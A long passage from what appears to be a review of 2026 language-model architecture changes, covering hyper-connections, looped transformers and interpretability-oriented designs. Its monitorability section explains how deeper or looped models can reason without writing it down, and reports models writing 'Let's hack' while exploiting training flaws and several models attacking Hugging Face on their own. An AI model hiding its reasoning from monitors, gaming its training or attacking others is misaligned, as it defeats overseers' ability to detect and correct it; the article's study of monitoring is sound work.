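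DeepSeek's solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires the mixing matrix to have no negative entries and every row and column to sum to one. The row sums make each new stream a weighted average of the old ones, and the column sums keep the total across the streams the same. In the backward pass, gradients are also combined by weighted averages. Multiplying two such matrices gives another of the same kind, so mixing can't amplify the signal however many layers there are.

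The matrix in the example above already meets these conditions, so 4 and 2 became 3.8 and 2.2, which still add up to 6. To produce such a matrix, the model makes all the entries positive, then repeatedly rescales each column and row to sum to one. DeepSeek stops after 20 rounds, which leaves a small error. The largest amplification across the whole 27-billion-parameter model was about 1.6.

Under this constraint, repeated mixing can erase the differences between streams. Applied 60 times with no new layer outputs, the example matrix would turn 4 and 2 into 3 and 3. A model can avoid this by learning to mix very little. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) argues that the constraint limits what the model can express and proposes a looser one.

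### What mHC gains and costs

Xie and colleagues compared three versions of the 27-billion-parameter model, each trained on 262 billion tokens:

| Test | Ordinary stream | Hyper-connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| Average of all eight tests | 53.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 |

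The unconstrained version recovered from its jump in loss and still beat the ordinary model on every test. Most of the gain therefore came from hyper-connections themselves, while the constraint mainly made training more reliable. mHC's final loss was 0.021 lower than the ordinary model's, and this advantage shrank only slightly as models grew from 3 billion to 27 billion parameters.

Hyper-connections need little arithmetic but move a lot of data. To maintain four streams, a simple implementation reads and writes about 11 times as many numbers as ordinary addition does. DeepSeek wrote kernels that combine several steps, recomputed some intermediate values instead of storing them, and rescheduled communication between chips. Xie and colleagues report that these measures kept the added training time to 6.7%.

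If we assume the ordinary model's loss was about 2, a reduction of 0.021 gives a compute multiplier of about 1.24. The extra training time lowers this to 1.16, which would still save nearly $70 million on a $500 million training run. A laboratory without DeepSeek's kernels could easily lose the whole gain to slower training.

### The spread in 2026

Zhao and colleagues state that DeepSeek-V3 used hyper-connections, but this is a mistake. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists mHC among the changes from V3, which had conventional residual connections. Raschka's gallery also first mentions mHC in V4, and later cards show how the idea spread:

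| Release | Model | Total parameters | Replacement for simple addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | mHC |
| July 2026 | Motif Technologies' model | 314 billion | Modified mHC |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Block attention residuals |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | Four-stream mHC |
| August 2026 | Experimental Qwen model | 125 billion, plus embeddings | Four gated residual branches |
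| August 2026 | Tencent Hy4 | 770 billion | Four-stream identity hyper-connections |
| November 2026 | ERNIE 5.5 Flash | 280 billion | Four-stream mHC |

Hyper-connections had been public for 19 months when DeepSeek released V4, and three other developers released models with some version of them within about four months of V4. This fits the prediction that laboratories wait for someone else to take the risk first, although some of the three developers may have started work after DeepSeek's paper in December 2025.

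The new designs are still in the minority. Of the gallery's 23 cards for October and November 2026, two describe hyper-connections and two describe attention residuals. The card for Z.ai's larger GLM-5.4 mentions neither, even though Z.ai had used mHC in GLM-5.3-Flash.

Hy4's version may be simpler than DeepSeek's. The name "identity hyper-connections" suggests that each stream passes on its own content unmixed, so that streams affect one another only through the layers. This would remove the source of the instability, but in DeepSeek's tests the mixing matrix alone accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 reduction in loss. Those tests never tried learned reading and writing weights without mixing, so they don't show how well the weights work on their own.

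*GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the identity version works. Its design, which gives different parts of a layer different mixtures of the streams, was 35% more efficient to train than a pre-norm model and 10% more efficient than identity hyper-connections. These figures imply that the identity version is about 23% more efficient to train than pre-norm.

### Attention residuals

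Moonshot took a different approach in Kimi K3. Attention residuals let each layer choose among the outputs of earlier layers, much as ordinary attention chooses among earlier tokens. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to layer l as

Σ a(l, i) v_i, where a(l, i) = exp(q_l · Norm(v_i)) / Σ exp(q_l · Norm(v_j))

Both sums cover the embedding v_0 and the outputs of all earlier layers. The model learns a query vector q_l for each layer. The weights always sum to 1, whereas an ordinary residual stream gives every v_i a weight of 1.

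The full version has to keep every earlier output. K3 has 93 blocks with two layers each, so its last layer would choose among 186 vectors. K3 instead uses the block form, which divides the layers into eight groups and adds up the outputs within each group. A layer then chooses among the embedding, the totals of the finished groups and the running total of its own group.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes a separate test on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, in which the block form lowered the loss by about 0.017 and raised the score on English school mathematics problems by 4.9 points.

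### Why Tencent's results were so different

In Tencent's test at 1.2 billion parameters, hyper-connections lowered the benchmark average by 0.020 and attention residuals lowered it by 0.061. A 3-billion-parameter model with hyper-connections then diverged at step 18,300 of a planned 44,000.

For hyper-connections, the main explanation is that Tencent tested a different design. Its version had one ordinary stream and a second that kept a slowly changing average of layer outputs. It had no reading weights or mixing matrix, because the team's shared code didn't give the residual connection access to a layer's input. In ByteDance's experiments, fixing the reading and mixing weights at their starting values removed most of the benefit. The divergence at 3 billion parameters also can't be the failure that DeepSeek found, since Tencent's version had no mixing matrices to multiply together. Tencent's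 result is evidence against its simplified design, but very weak evidence about the original.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that hyper-connections might help only in much larger models, and they cite a result at 671 billion parameters. The ByteDance paper contains no such result. Its largest models have about 7 billion parameters, and it reports clear gains at 1 billion, close to the size of Tencent's model. Model size is therefore a poor explanation for the difference in results, though ByteDance trained on about 20 times as many tokens.

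Attention residuals are harder to explain. Tencent tested the full version, and Zhao and colleagues report that their code matches the original paper line by line. But their formula divides each score by √d, where d is the width of the stream, and the formulas in *Depth Memory* and *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) do not. At a width of 2,048, the division makes a given change in a query move the scores about a forty-fifth as far, so the model may be slow to learn which layers to favor. Nobody has published a test of whether the division matters.

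The size of the failure also suggests a problem with the implementation or the training settings. Tencent's model with attention residuals had a loss of 2.817, compared with 2.489 for the baseline. By the C^(−0.05) rule, the baseline could reach a loss of 2.817 with about a twelfth of the compute. If the method only needed a larger model, the penalty should have started to shrink at 3 billion parameters, but it grew slightly, from 0.061 to 0.067. The block form may also be easier to train than the full one, because it still adds outputs normally within each group.

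The large laboratories may also have adopted these designs on too little evidence. DeepSeek's largest published comparison used a model about one sixtieth the size of V4-Pro, and V4 changed its attention and its training algorithm at the same time, so its success doesn't show how much mHC contributed. Most of the favorable results also come from teams that invented or chose the method. Still, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Li's team all found that some form of hyper-connections beat an ordinary residual stream, and Tencent tested none of those forms. The public evidence for attention residuals is weaker, with one large failure and a modest success in a different form.

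A laboratory doesn't need to believe the full published gain to adopt mHC. On a large training run, even a multiplier of 1.05 after all the slowdowns would probably save more than the necessary kernels would cost. The risk of a failed run matters more. V4, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model with mHC, trained successfully on 33 trillion tokens, which gave other laboratories evidence about that risk that no small test could provide.

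## Recurrent depth: an efficiency gain that worries safety researchers

Recurrent depth changes how often a layer runs, whereas hyper-connections and attention residuals change how a layer's output reaches later layers. Researchers also call this design a looped transformer. It sends every token through some of its layers two or more times, which adds computation without adding parameters. Changes to normalization or attention rarely interest anyone outside the field, but safety researchers have publicly protested recurrent depth because they fear it lets models do more reasoning that nobody can read.

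### Running the same layers twice

Z.ai's GLM-5.4, from November 2026, stores 78 layers. The first 26 run once, the next 28 run twice and the last 24 run once:

26 + (28 × 2) + 24 = 106 layer applications per token

The second pass uses the same weights as the first but starts from the first pass's output vector, so it produces a different result. In principle, a layer that looks up a fact on the first pass could use that fact on the second.

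The loop mainly saves memory. GLM-5.4 has about 750 billion parameters, nearly all of them in its layers, so 28 more separate layers would add roughly 270 billion. Storing those at 16 bits per parameter would take seven more 80-gigabyte chips.

Recurrent depth doesn't save arithmetic, because running one layer twice takes about as much work as running two different layers once. Training also takes about as much computation as with separate layers, since gradients have to travel back through every pass, according to 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation of Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026). GLM-5.4 does up to 36% more layer computation per token than it would without the loop. With a fixed amount of training compute, it can therefore be trained on about 26% fewer tokens, and it has to learn more from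 each one to compensate.

Looping can also enlarge the key-value cache, because each pass produces its own keys and values. GLM-5.4 avoids most of this increase. On the second pass, a layer reuses the distant keys and values it selected on the first and adds only a window of 128 recent tokens. Raschka estimates that the part of GLM-5.4's cache that grows with context length takes 93 KiB per token, the same as in GLM-5.2, which has 78 layers and no loop.

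### A long wait between the idea and its use

In 2018, "Universal Transformers" proposed applying one block repeatedly. Three years later, Narang and colleagues couldn't get the design to match their baseline. By the rule that loss scales with compute as C^(−0.05), the baseline could have reached the loss of their best version of the design with less than half the compute.

Researchers kept working on loops, but large developers adopted mixtures of experts, which take the opposite approach and add parameters with little extra computation. That was probably the better choice while computing power was scarcer than memory. Now that large models need dozens of chips just to store their experts, a design that gets better results from the same weights is more attractive.

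Several research models revived the idea in 2025, including Huginn, ByteDance's Ouro and Google's Mixture-of-Recursions. Later work on two of them suggests that the extra passes don't always help as much as they could. *LoopCD* (2026), a summary of research at Apple, describes a way to choose each token by favoring candidates whose probability rose between the first and last passes. This raised a 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 61.9% to 73.3% without retraining. On a programming test, Huginn's score rose from 22.6% to 31.7%.

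The Apple team also halved the number of passes. With the new method, accuracy in all six settings was at least as high as with the full number of passes and ordinary decoding, and the model did 22.5 to 48.2% less arithmetic. These settings used only multiple-choice questions, and the saving was counted in operations rather than measured in time. The method also lowered some mathematics scores. Still, developers who now use four passes might need only two.

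Nanbeige 4.2, a model with about 4 billion parameters released in July 2026, is a simpler case. It runs its whole stack of 22 layers twice, for 44 layer applications. A conventional 44-layer model of the same width would need about twice as many parameters in its layers, which matters for a model that has to fit on a single small chip. According to 机器之心, Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass improved the model further, but not enough to justify the extra computation. They also tried sharing one cache between the two passes. That would have cut the cache from 176 to 88 KiB per token, but the model performed worse, so they released the version with separate caches.

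Greater depth may become more valuable as models grow. Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, point out that leading models still have around 100 layers, as GPT-3 did six years ago, although nearly everything else about them has grown enormously. Many of those layers contribute little, so Vegesna and Dahal estimate how many shape a prediction by decoding the residual stream after every block and finding where the result comes close to the final output. Increasing this computational depth gave a compute multiplier of 1.6 at 10^20 operations, and they project 3.1 at 10^26.

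The projection covers a millionfold increase in compute, so the second figure is very uncertain. It also concerns depth in general, which developers can increase with separate layers as well as loops. But even a multiplier of 1.6 would save about $188 million on a $500 million training run, more than enough to pay for new kernels and several failed attempts.

### Why developers can read a model's reasoning

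A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, and developers can have another AI model read this text and flag signs of misbehavior. The signs can be blatant. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) mentions models that wrote "Let's hack" while exploiting flaws in their training. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading chains of thought catches more misbehavior than watching actions alone, and that longer chains are typically easier to monitor.

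The method works partly because of the transformer's design. Within a single token's computation, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Attention lets a layer use what the same layer computed for earlier tokens, but it never sends a late layer's result back to an early layer. That result can get back only through the text, when the model writes a token that then enters the first layer.

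A model with L layer applications that has written n tokens of reasoning can therefore carry out a chain of at most

L × (n + 1)

steps in which each depends on the one before. Suppose that a problem needs 10,000 such steps. With 78 layer applications per token, the model has to write at least 128 tokens on the way. With GLM-5.4's 106, it needs at least 94.

These are lower limits, and real chains of thought are often much longer, but the example shows why depth matters. A loop with two passes can at most double the number of steps between written tokens. With 100 passes, the model could solve the same problem after writing a single token.

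Korbak and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, distinguished between a model's need to think out loud and its tendency to do so. Extra depth weakens the need, because the model can solve more problems within the computation for one token. It may still tend to write out its reasoning, but this is less reassuring, since a model that can do without the text might leave out the part that matters. They warned that new architectures could lose the safety advantage of readable reasoning altogether if models no longer had to put any thoughts into words, and asked developers to weigh this before adopting such a design.

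They also cautioned that a model can write down some of its reasoning and leave out the rest, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. Monitoring a chain of thought gives the best evidence about harms that require long planning.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, about two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. Its source was an anonymous person "with knowledge of Astra's development", according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning that a model does in its internal vectors instead of in words.

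Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent safety researcher who also worked on the 2025 paper, wrote that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, found that several experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network raised the practical objection that when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own in July, investigators relied on the models' chains of thought to work out what had happened.

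Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, didn't deny that Astra used recurrence. He replied that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring and that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He expected monitoring to become harder anyway, "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that he also warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored.

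Pachocki's figure is reassuring if it is right, because it rules out the many passes that would make written reasoning unnecessary. It is hard to check because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers. If GPT-4 had about 100, Astra could apply up to 200 per token. By the formula above, that would halve the minimum amount of text needed for a long problem. This would be a real loss, but the model would still have to write out much of its reasoning. A loop also isn't dangerous in itself. GLM-5.4, which has one, makes 106 layer applications per token, only 14% more than the 93 in Kimi K3, which has no loop.

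Astra wrote shorter chains of thought than its predecessors, and some readers took this as a sign of hidden reasoning. Raschka disagreed, arguing that a stronger model needs fewer tokens because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. He compared Luna and Sol, two versions of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6. Luna used 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody took Sol's lower token use as a sign of hidden reasoning.

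This is a good reason not to infer a loop from a short chain of thought, but it is less reassuring about safety, because a short chain gives a monitor less to read, whatever made it short. Kahn describes recurrent depth as reducing the computing power needed for each prompt, but a loop increases the work per token. If it adds 36% per token, as in GLM-5.4, an answer takes less computing power only if the model writes at least 26% fewer tokens. A company that adopts loops to reduce the computing power per answer therefore needs shorter reasoning, while one that adopts them to save memory does not.

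OpenAI's tests confirmed that Astra was harder to monitor. The system card, quoted at length in *astra is hard to monitor* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Astra's chains of thought contained less evidence of misbehavior than those of earlier models. But OpenAI's monitors read actions as well as reasoning, and its staff said the monitors still worked reliably. Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 paper and by then at OpenAI, attributed the decline in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture or to direct training pressure on the chain of thought.

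Mowshowitz doubted that intelligence explained the whole drop, which was larger than earlier trends suggested and which, as far as he could tell, nobody had predicted. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated that, without a chain of thought, Astra could do mathematics tasks that take a person up to about 30 minutes. Mowshowitz would have expected 5 to 9 minutes based on Astra's general ability. AISI cautioned that some of the test questions might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the result.

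Neither side could settle the question from outside evidence. Astra differed from its predecessors in training and data as well as architecture, so comparing the models can't isolate the loop's effect as an ablation would.

### Perplexity and unwritten reasoning

In November OpenAI published a broader investigation, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which examined the influence of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training data written by other models. Its two indirect measures were how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it can follow instructions about what its chain of thought should look like, which is called controllability. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had explained in March that low controllability is desirable because a model that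 can't shape its reasoning text on request is also less likely to be able to disguise it.

| Influence | Effect that OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Lower perplexity after pretraining | Better reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Some changes to the architecture | Better reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability |
| Training data written by models | Can increase controllability |

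OpenAI called both measures imperfect but concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. Pachocki was a senior author.

The results support the critics' claim in September that architecture can matter for monitoring. They also support Pachocki's claim that monitoring would get harder without any new architecture, because pretraining aims to lower perplexity and lower perplexity also makes monitoring harder.

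Controllability had also been rising before Astra. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. The November study links this ability to reinforcement learning and model-written data, so there is little reason to attribute it to the loop. However, OpenAI's account has changed. Mowshowitz noted that the company reported in March that reinforcement learning reduced controllability.

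In December, draganover (2026) collected evidence in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that a model's perplexity after pretraining strongly predicts how well its finished version performs without written reasoning. draganover argued that architectural improvements such as loops can raise this ability further, and called on all leading laboratories to publish both figures for their models, as OpenAI had done.

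Pachocki (2026) reported OpenAI's perplexity figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and suggested using the measure in shared safety standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that the curve hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from reasoning models. Perplexity then improved rapidly from GPT-5.3 onward.

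If perplexity drives unwritten reasoning, that would explain why monitoring became an urgent problem only in 2026. Models first got better at using written reasoning, then began to need it less. But the evidence is a correlation, and newer models also differ in their data and training. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was partly an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had used only a small amount of test text. Recurrent depth was also added to Astra during the same period of rapid improvement, so the timing doesn't show how much recurrent depth and perplexity each contributed.

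If lower loss means more unwritten reasoning, then most successful changes to the transformer, including gated activations and mixtures of experts, have also made models slightly harder to monitor. Nobody objected to gated activations such as SwiGLU on those grounds. A loop deserves special attention only if it adds more unwritten reasoning than its effect on perplexity would predict. That is plausible, because looping directly increases the number of steps a model can take between written tokens, and OpenAI's study lists architecture separately from perplexity.

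Other testers agree on the general direction. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make models monitorable were weakening. The full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected.

Training may recover some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. This helped all three models whose chains of thought the team had deliberately made less informative, as well as models without such damage. But the damage came from changes in training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would work on a model that needs less written reasoning because it is deeper.

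### Did Astra start a trend?

The critics mainly feared that other developers would follow OpenAI. Looped models did become more common after September 2026. In Raschka's gallery, only one card from late April to the end of September describes a looped model, Nanbeige 4.2, compared with 3 of the 23 cards from October and November.

| Model | Release | Stored layers | Layer applications per token |
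|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige 4.2 | 21 July | 22 | 22 × 2 = 44 |
| NVIDIA's 4-billion-parameter model | 16 October | 36 | 8 + (20 × 2) + 8 = 56 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 November | 24 | 6 + (12 × 3) + 6 = 48 |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 November | 78 | 26 + (28 × 2) + 24 = 106 |

The three later models loop only their middle layers, probably because the first layers specialize in processing the input tokens and the last in predicting the next one. NVIDIA's model and Inkling 2 Mini also feed the output of the first layers into every pass, which should preserve information about the original text as the loop repeats. None of the developers simply copied Nanbeige, and they couldn't have copied Astra, because OpenAI hadn't published its design.

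Astra is unlikely to have inspired all of them. NVIDIA released its model about six weeks after The Information's report, which is very little time to design, train and test a new architecture. Z.ai had 12 weeks and may have added the loop to an existing model, since GLM-5.4 has the same number of layers as GLM-5.2 and nearly the same number of parameters. That would have been quick enough for Astra to influence the decision, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The research models of 2025 and Nanbeige's release had already given every developer a reason to try loops.

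Astra could still lead other laboratories to adopt recurrent depth, because any that were waiting for a rival to go first now had a report that OpenAI's flagship used it. This influence doesn't require a published design or even an accurate report, since a developer only has to believe that a competitor is benefiting. Pachocki's warning about a race and his critics' fear of a precedent both assume that developers respond this way, though he blamed confused reporting and they blamed OpenAI's decision.

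So far the open models have stayed shallow. The deepest of the four applies 106 layers per token, close to GPT-3's depth in 2020, and none makes more than three passes. Nanbeige's developers stopped at two because a third required too much computation, so for now computation limits looping as effectively as any concern about safety does. If the gains from depth grow with scale, as Vegesna and Dahal project, the laboratories with the largest models will be the first to find more passes worth the computation.

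## Architectures built to be easier to interpret

A chain of thought shows only the reasoning that a model writes down. The rest happens in its internal vectors, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how those vectors and the model's weights produce an answer. Most of this research is on models that weren't designed to be understood, but a few teams have changed the architecture to make models easier to interpret.

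### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron in a transformer is one of the numbers in the middle of a feed-forward layer, after the activation function. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This makes a model's internal state harder to read than it would be if each neuron stood for one recognizable thing. *Softmax Linear Units*, by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), gives the example of a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. They found the problem especially severe in language models.

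The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features (properties of its input) than it has neurons. Suppose that a layer has only two numbers but has to represent three features. It can give each feature a direction, spaced 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only A is present, the layer holds (1, 0). A later layer can measure each feature with a dot product, which gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. ReLU then turns the negative results into zero, so all three readings are correct. If A and B are both present, the layer holds (0.5, 0.87), and each of them reads as 0.5 instead of 1. Most features are absent from most texts, so two are rarely present together, and the network can represent a third feature with only a small loss of accuracy. However, the layer's first number changes with all three features, so it has no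 single meaning.

If this explanation is right, polysemantic neurons are useful to the model, and an architecture that prevents them will tend to perform worse.

### Softmax linear units

Elhage's team at Anthropic tried to discourage superposition by replacing the activation function in the feed-forward layer. Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, is

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

where softmax turns the vector's entries into positive weights that sum to one, as attention does with its scores. SoLU changes (4, 0, 0, 0) to about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but it changes (1, 1, 1, 1) to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A feature that occupies one neuron passes through almost intact, while one spread over many neurons shrinks, so training has a reason to give features their own neurons.

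On its own, SoLU made a model perform like an ordinary one 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after it removed the penalty. The team trained models with up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, and each performed like an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size. Training was less than 1% slower.

To measure interpretability, members of the team spent a minute or two on each neuron, without knowing which model it came from, and looked at the passages that activated it most strongly. They marked the neuron interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of those activations. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. The team checked 60 neurons from each model, so the 64-layer result compares about 20 interpretable neurons with 25, a difference that chance could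 easily produce.

The added LayerNorm also seems to have undone part of SoLU's effect. SoLU shrinks the spread-out vector (1, −1, 1, −1) to (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), and LayerNorm then restores it to (1, −1, 1, −1). LayerNorm turns the concentrated vector (3.8, 0, 0, 0) into (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58). A researcher who looks at the neurons before LayerNorm sees the spread-out vector at a sixth of the concentrated one's length, although the next matrix receives both at length 2.

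Some features therefore became harder to see. One member of the team sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. The check was informal and not blinded, but its result fits the arithmetic. Elhage and colleagues warned that someone who studied only the clear neurons could wrongly believe they had found every feature.

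They later became more pessimistic about the measure, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when it activates strongly and several others when it activates weakly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic's next major attempt, did not change the architecture. It used a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to extract interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

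### Transformers with mostly zero weights

SoLU is meant to make neurons easier to interpret, but it leaves each one connected to every channel of the residual stream. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes models trained so that nearly every weight is zero, which limits each neuron to reading from and writing to only a few channels.

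Training starts with an ordinary dense model. After each update, the program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the others to zero. The share it keeps falls steadily over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. (A mixture of experts is also called sparse, but nearly all its weights are nonzero.)

The team trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, a set of connected parts that could do the task while everything else stayed frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with similar pretraining loss. Disabling only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the rest of the model couldn't do the task without it.

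Small circuits can still be hard to understand, so the researchers also worked through three by hand, which took about a day each. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the answer.

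Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a row in a list. It averages a bracket signal over the whole text so far and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 200 tokens they give only 0.01. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a mistake that nobody had yet observed is better evidence than a plausible story about a neuron. But the team chose the three circuits because they looked simple, and they found the explanation for the third, which tracks the type of a variable, only partly clean.

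Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. At that rate, training a sparse model to match a dense model that cost $500 million to train would cost at least $50 billion.

Hardware causes much of the inefficiency in training models whose weights are mostly zero. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second in the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its other units. Scattered nonzero weights don't form dense blocks, so they can't use the faster units efficiently. Training also calculates a gradient for every weight, including the zeros, because any zero weight might grow large enough to keep.

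This looks like a case of Hooker's hardware lottery, but Gao and colleagues argue that a special chip wouldn't fully solve the problem. A chip that fetches weights one at a time needs extra wiring to send each one to the right place, which leaves less room for arithmetic. They expect better software to narrow the gap but consider it infeasible to train an interpretable frontier model this way.

Size is another obstacle, because the team could not scale the models past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Widening a model without adding nonzero weights improved both its loss and its circuits. Training on more text also lowered the loss, but it generally made the circuits larger.

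### Linking sparse models to ordinary ones

Nobody is likely to deploy a weight-sparse model, so Gao and colleagues also tried to use one to explain a dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense model and connected the two with bridges, small networks that translate one model's internal vectors into the other's before every attention and feed-forward layer. They trained the combined system to reproduce the dense model's predictions even when a calculation began in one model and finished in the other.

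The researchers then found the part of the sparse model that recorded the type of quotation mark, changed its value from double to single, and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to end the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second experiment, which tested whether a line of code should end in a colon. These two successes in a four-layer model show that the method can work, but not that it would find everything important in a large model.

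*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of a sparse model's nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, which was not true of a dense model with 70 million parameters.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. In each feed-forward layer of the main model, only the 8 most active of 8,192 neurons affect the output for any one token. The researchers had a language model describe what activates a neuron, then tested whether the description could predict which new passages would activate it, a test on which guessing scores 0.5.

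| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, similar loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Only 8 neurons active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Most of the gain came from limiting activity; width alone raised the score only slightly. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense one to reach a similar loss. That is far less overhead than sparse weights require, and Korznikov and colleagues suggest that mixtures of experts could supply the extra width with modest additional computation. But their model has only five layers and was trained on short children's stories, and SoLU's benefit nearly disappeared in a model thousands of times larger.

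### Routing predictions through named concepts

A concept-bottleneck model uses concepts that people choose in advance, whereas the designs described so far leave researchers to discover what each neuron means. The model predicts which concepts apply to an input, then calculates its answer from those predictions. In a classifier for bird photographs, the concepts might include wing color and beak shape.

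No short list of concepts covers everything a language model needs to know, so the American company Guide Labs built a list of over 33,000 for Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model it released in February 2026. The company's software labeled more than a trillion tokens of training text with these concepts, which range from broad topics to tones such as sarcasm (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*).

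Steerling-8B's concept module sits between the last transformer block and the output matrix. It splits the final vector h into three parts:

h = known + unknown + residual

The known part is a weighted sum of vectors for the labeled concepts. The unknown part is a similar sum for about three times as many concepts that the model learned without labels, and the residual is whatever remains. The score for token y is the dot product of h with that token's row W_y in the output matrix, so it splits exactly as well:

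score(y) = known · W_y + unknown · W_y + residual · W_y

If the parts contribute 3, 4 and 1, the score is 8, and the concepts account for 7/8 of it, or 87.5%. Steerling's actual average was 87.6% before instruction tuning. That figure counts known and unknown concepts together, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction depends on named concepts.

The module is also less of a bottleneck than its name suggests. The residual contains everything the concepts miss, so the three parts always add up to the original vector, and splitting it doesn't change a finished model's scores. Training randomly removes some of the residual to push the model to use the concepts. Removing all of it would have forced every prediction through the concepts, but the team kept the residual because performance fell too much without it in small tests.

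*Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' release announcement, says the model can trace any token to its input context, understandable concepts and training data. But the technical paper makes weaker claims. The method for tracing training data finds passages that resemble the output, which doesn't establish that they influenced it. The paper also doesn't claim that the whole model is understandable. The model's concept module shows that a concept such as "sports" raised a token's score, but not how dozens of ordinary transformer layers computed that the concept applied.

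### What Steerling-8B costs

The module accounts for about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and the share would fall below 1% in a frontier model. Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the module over a thousandfold range of compute and concluded that interpretability imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as models scale.

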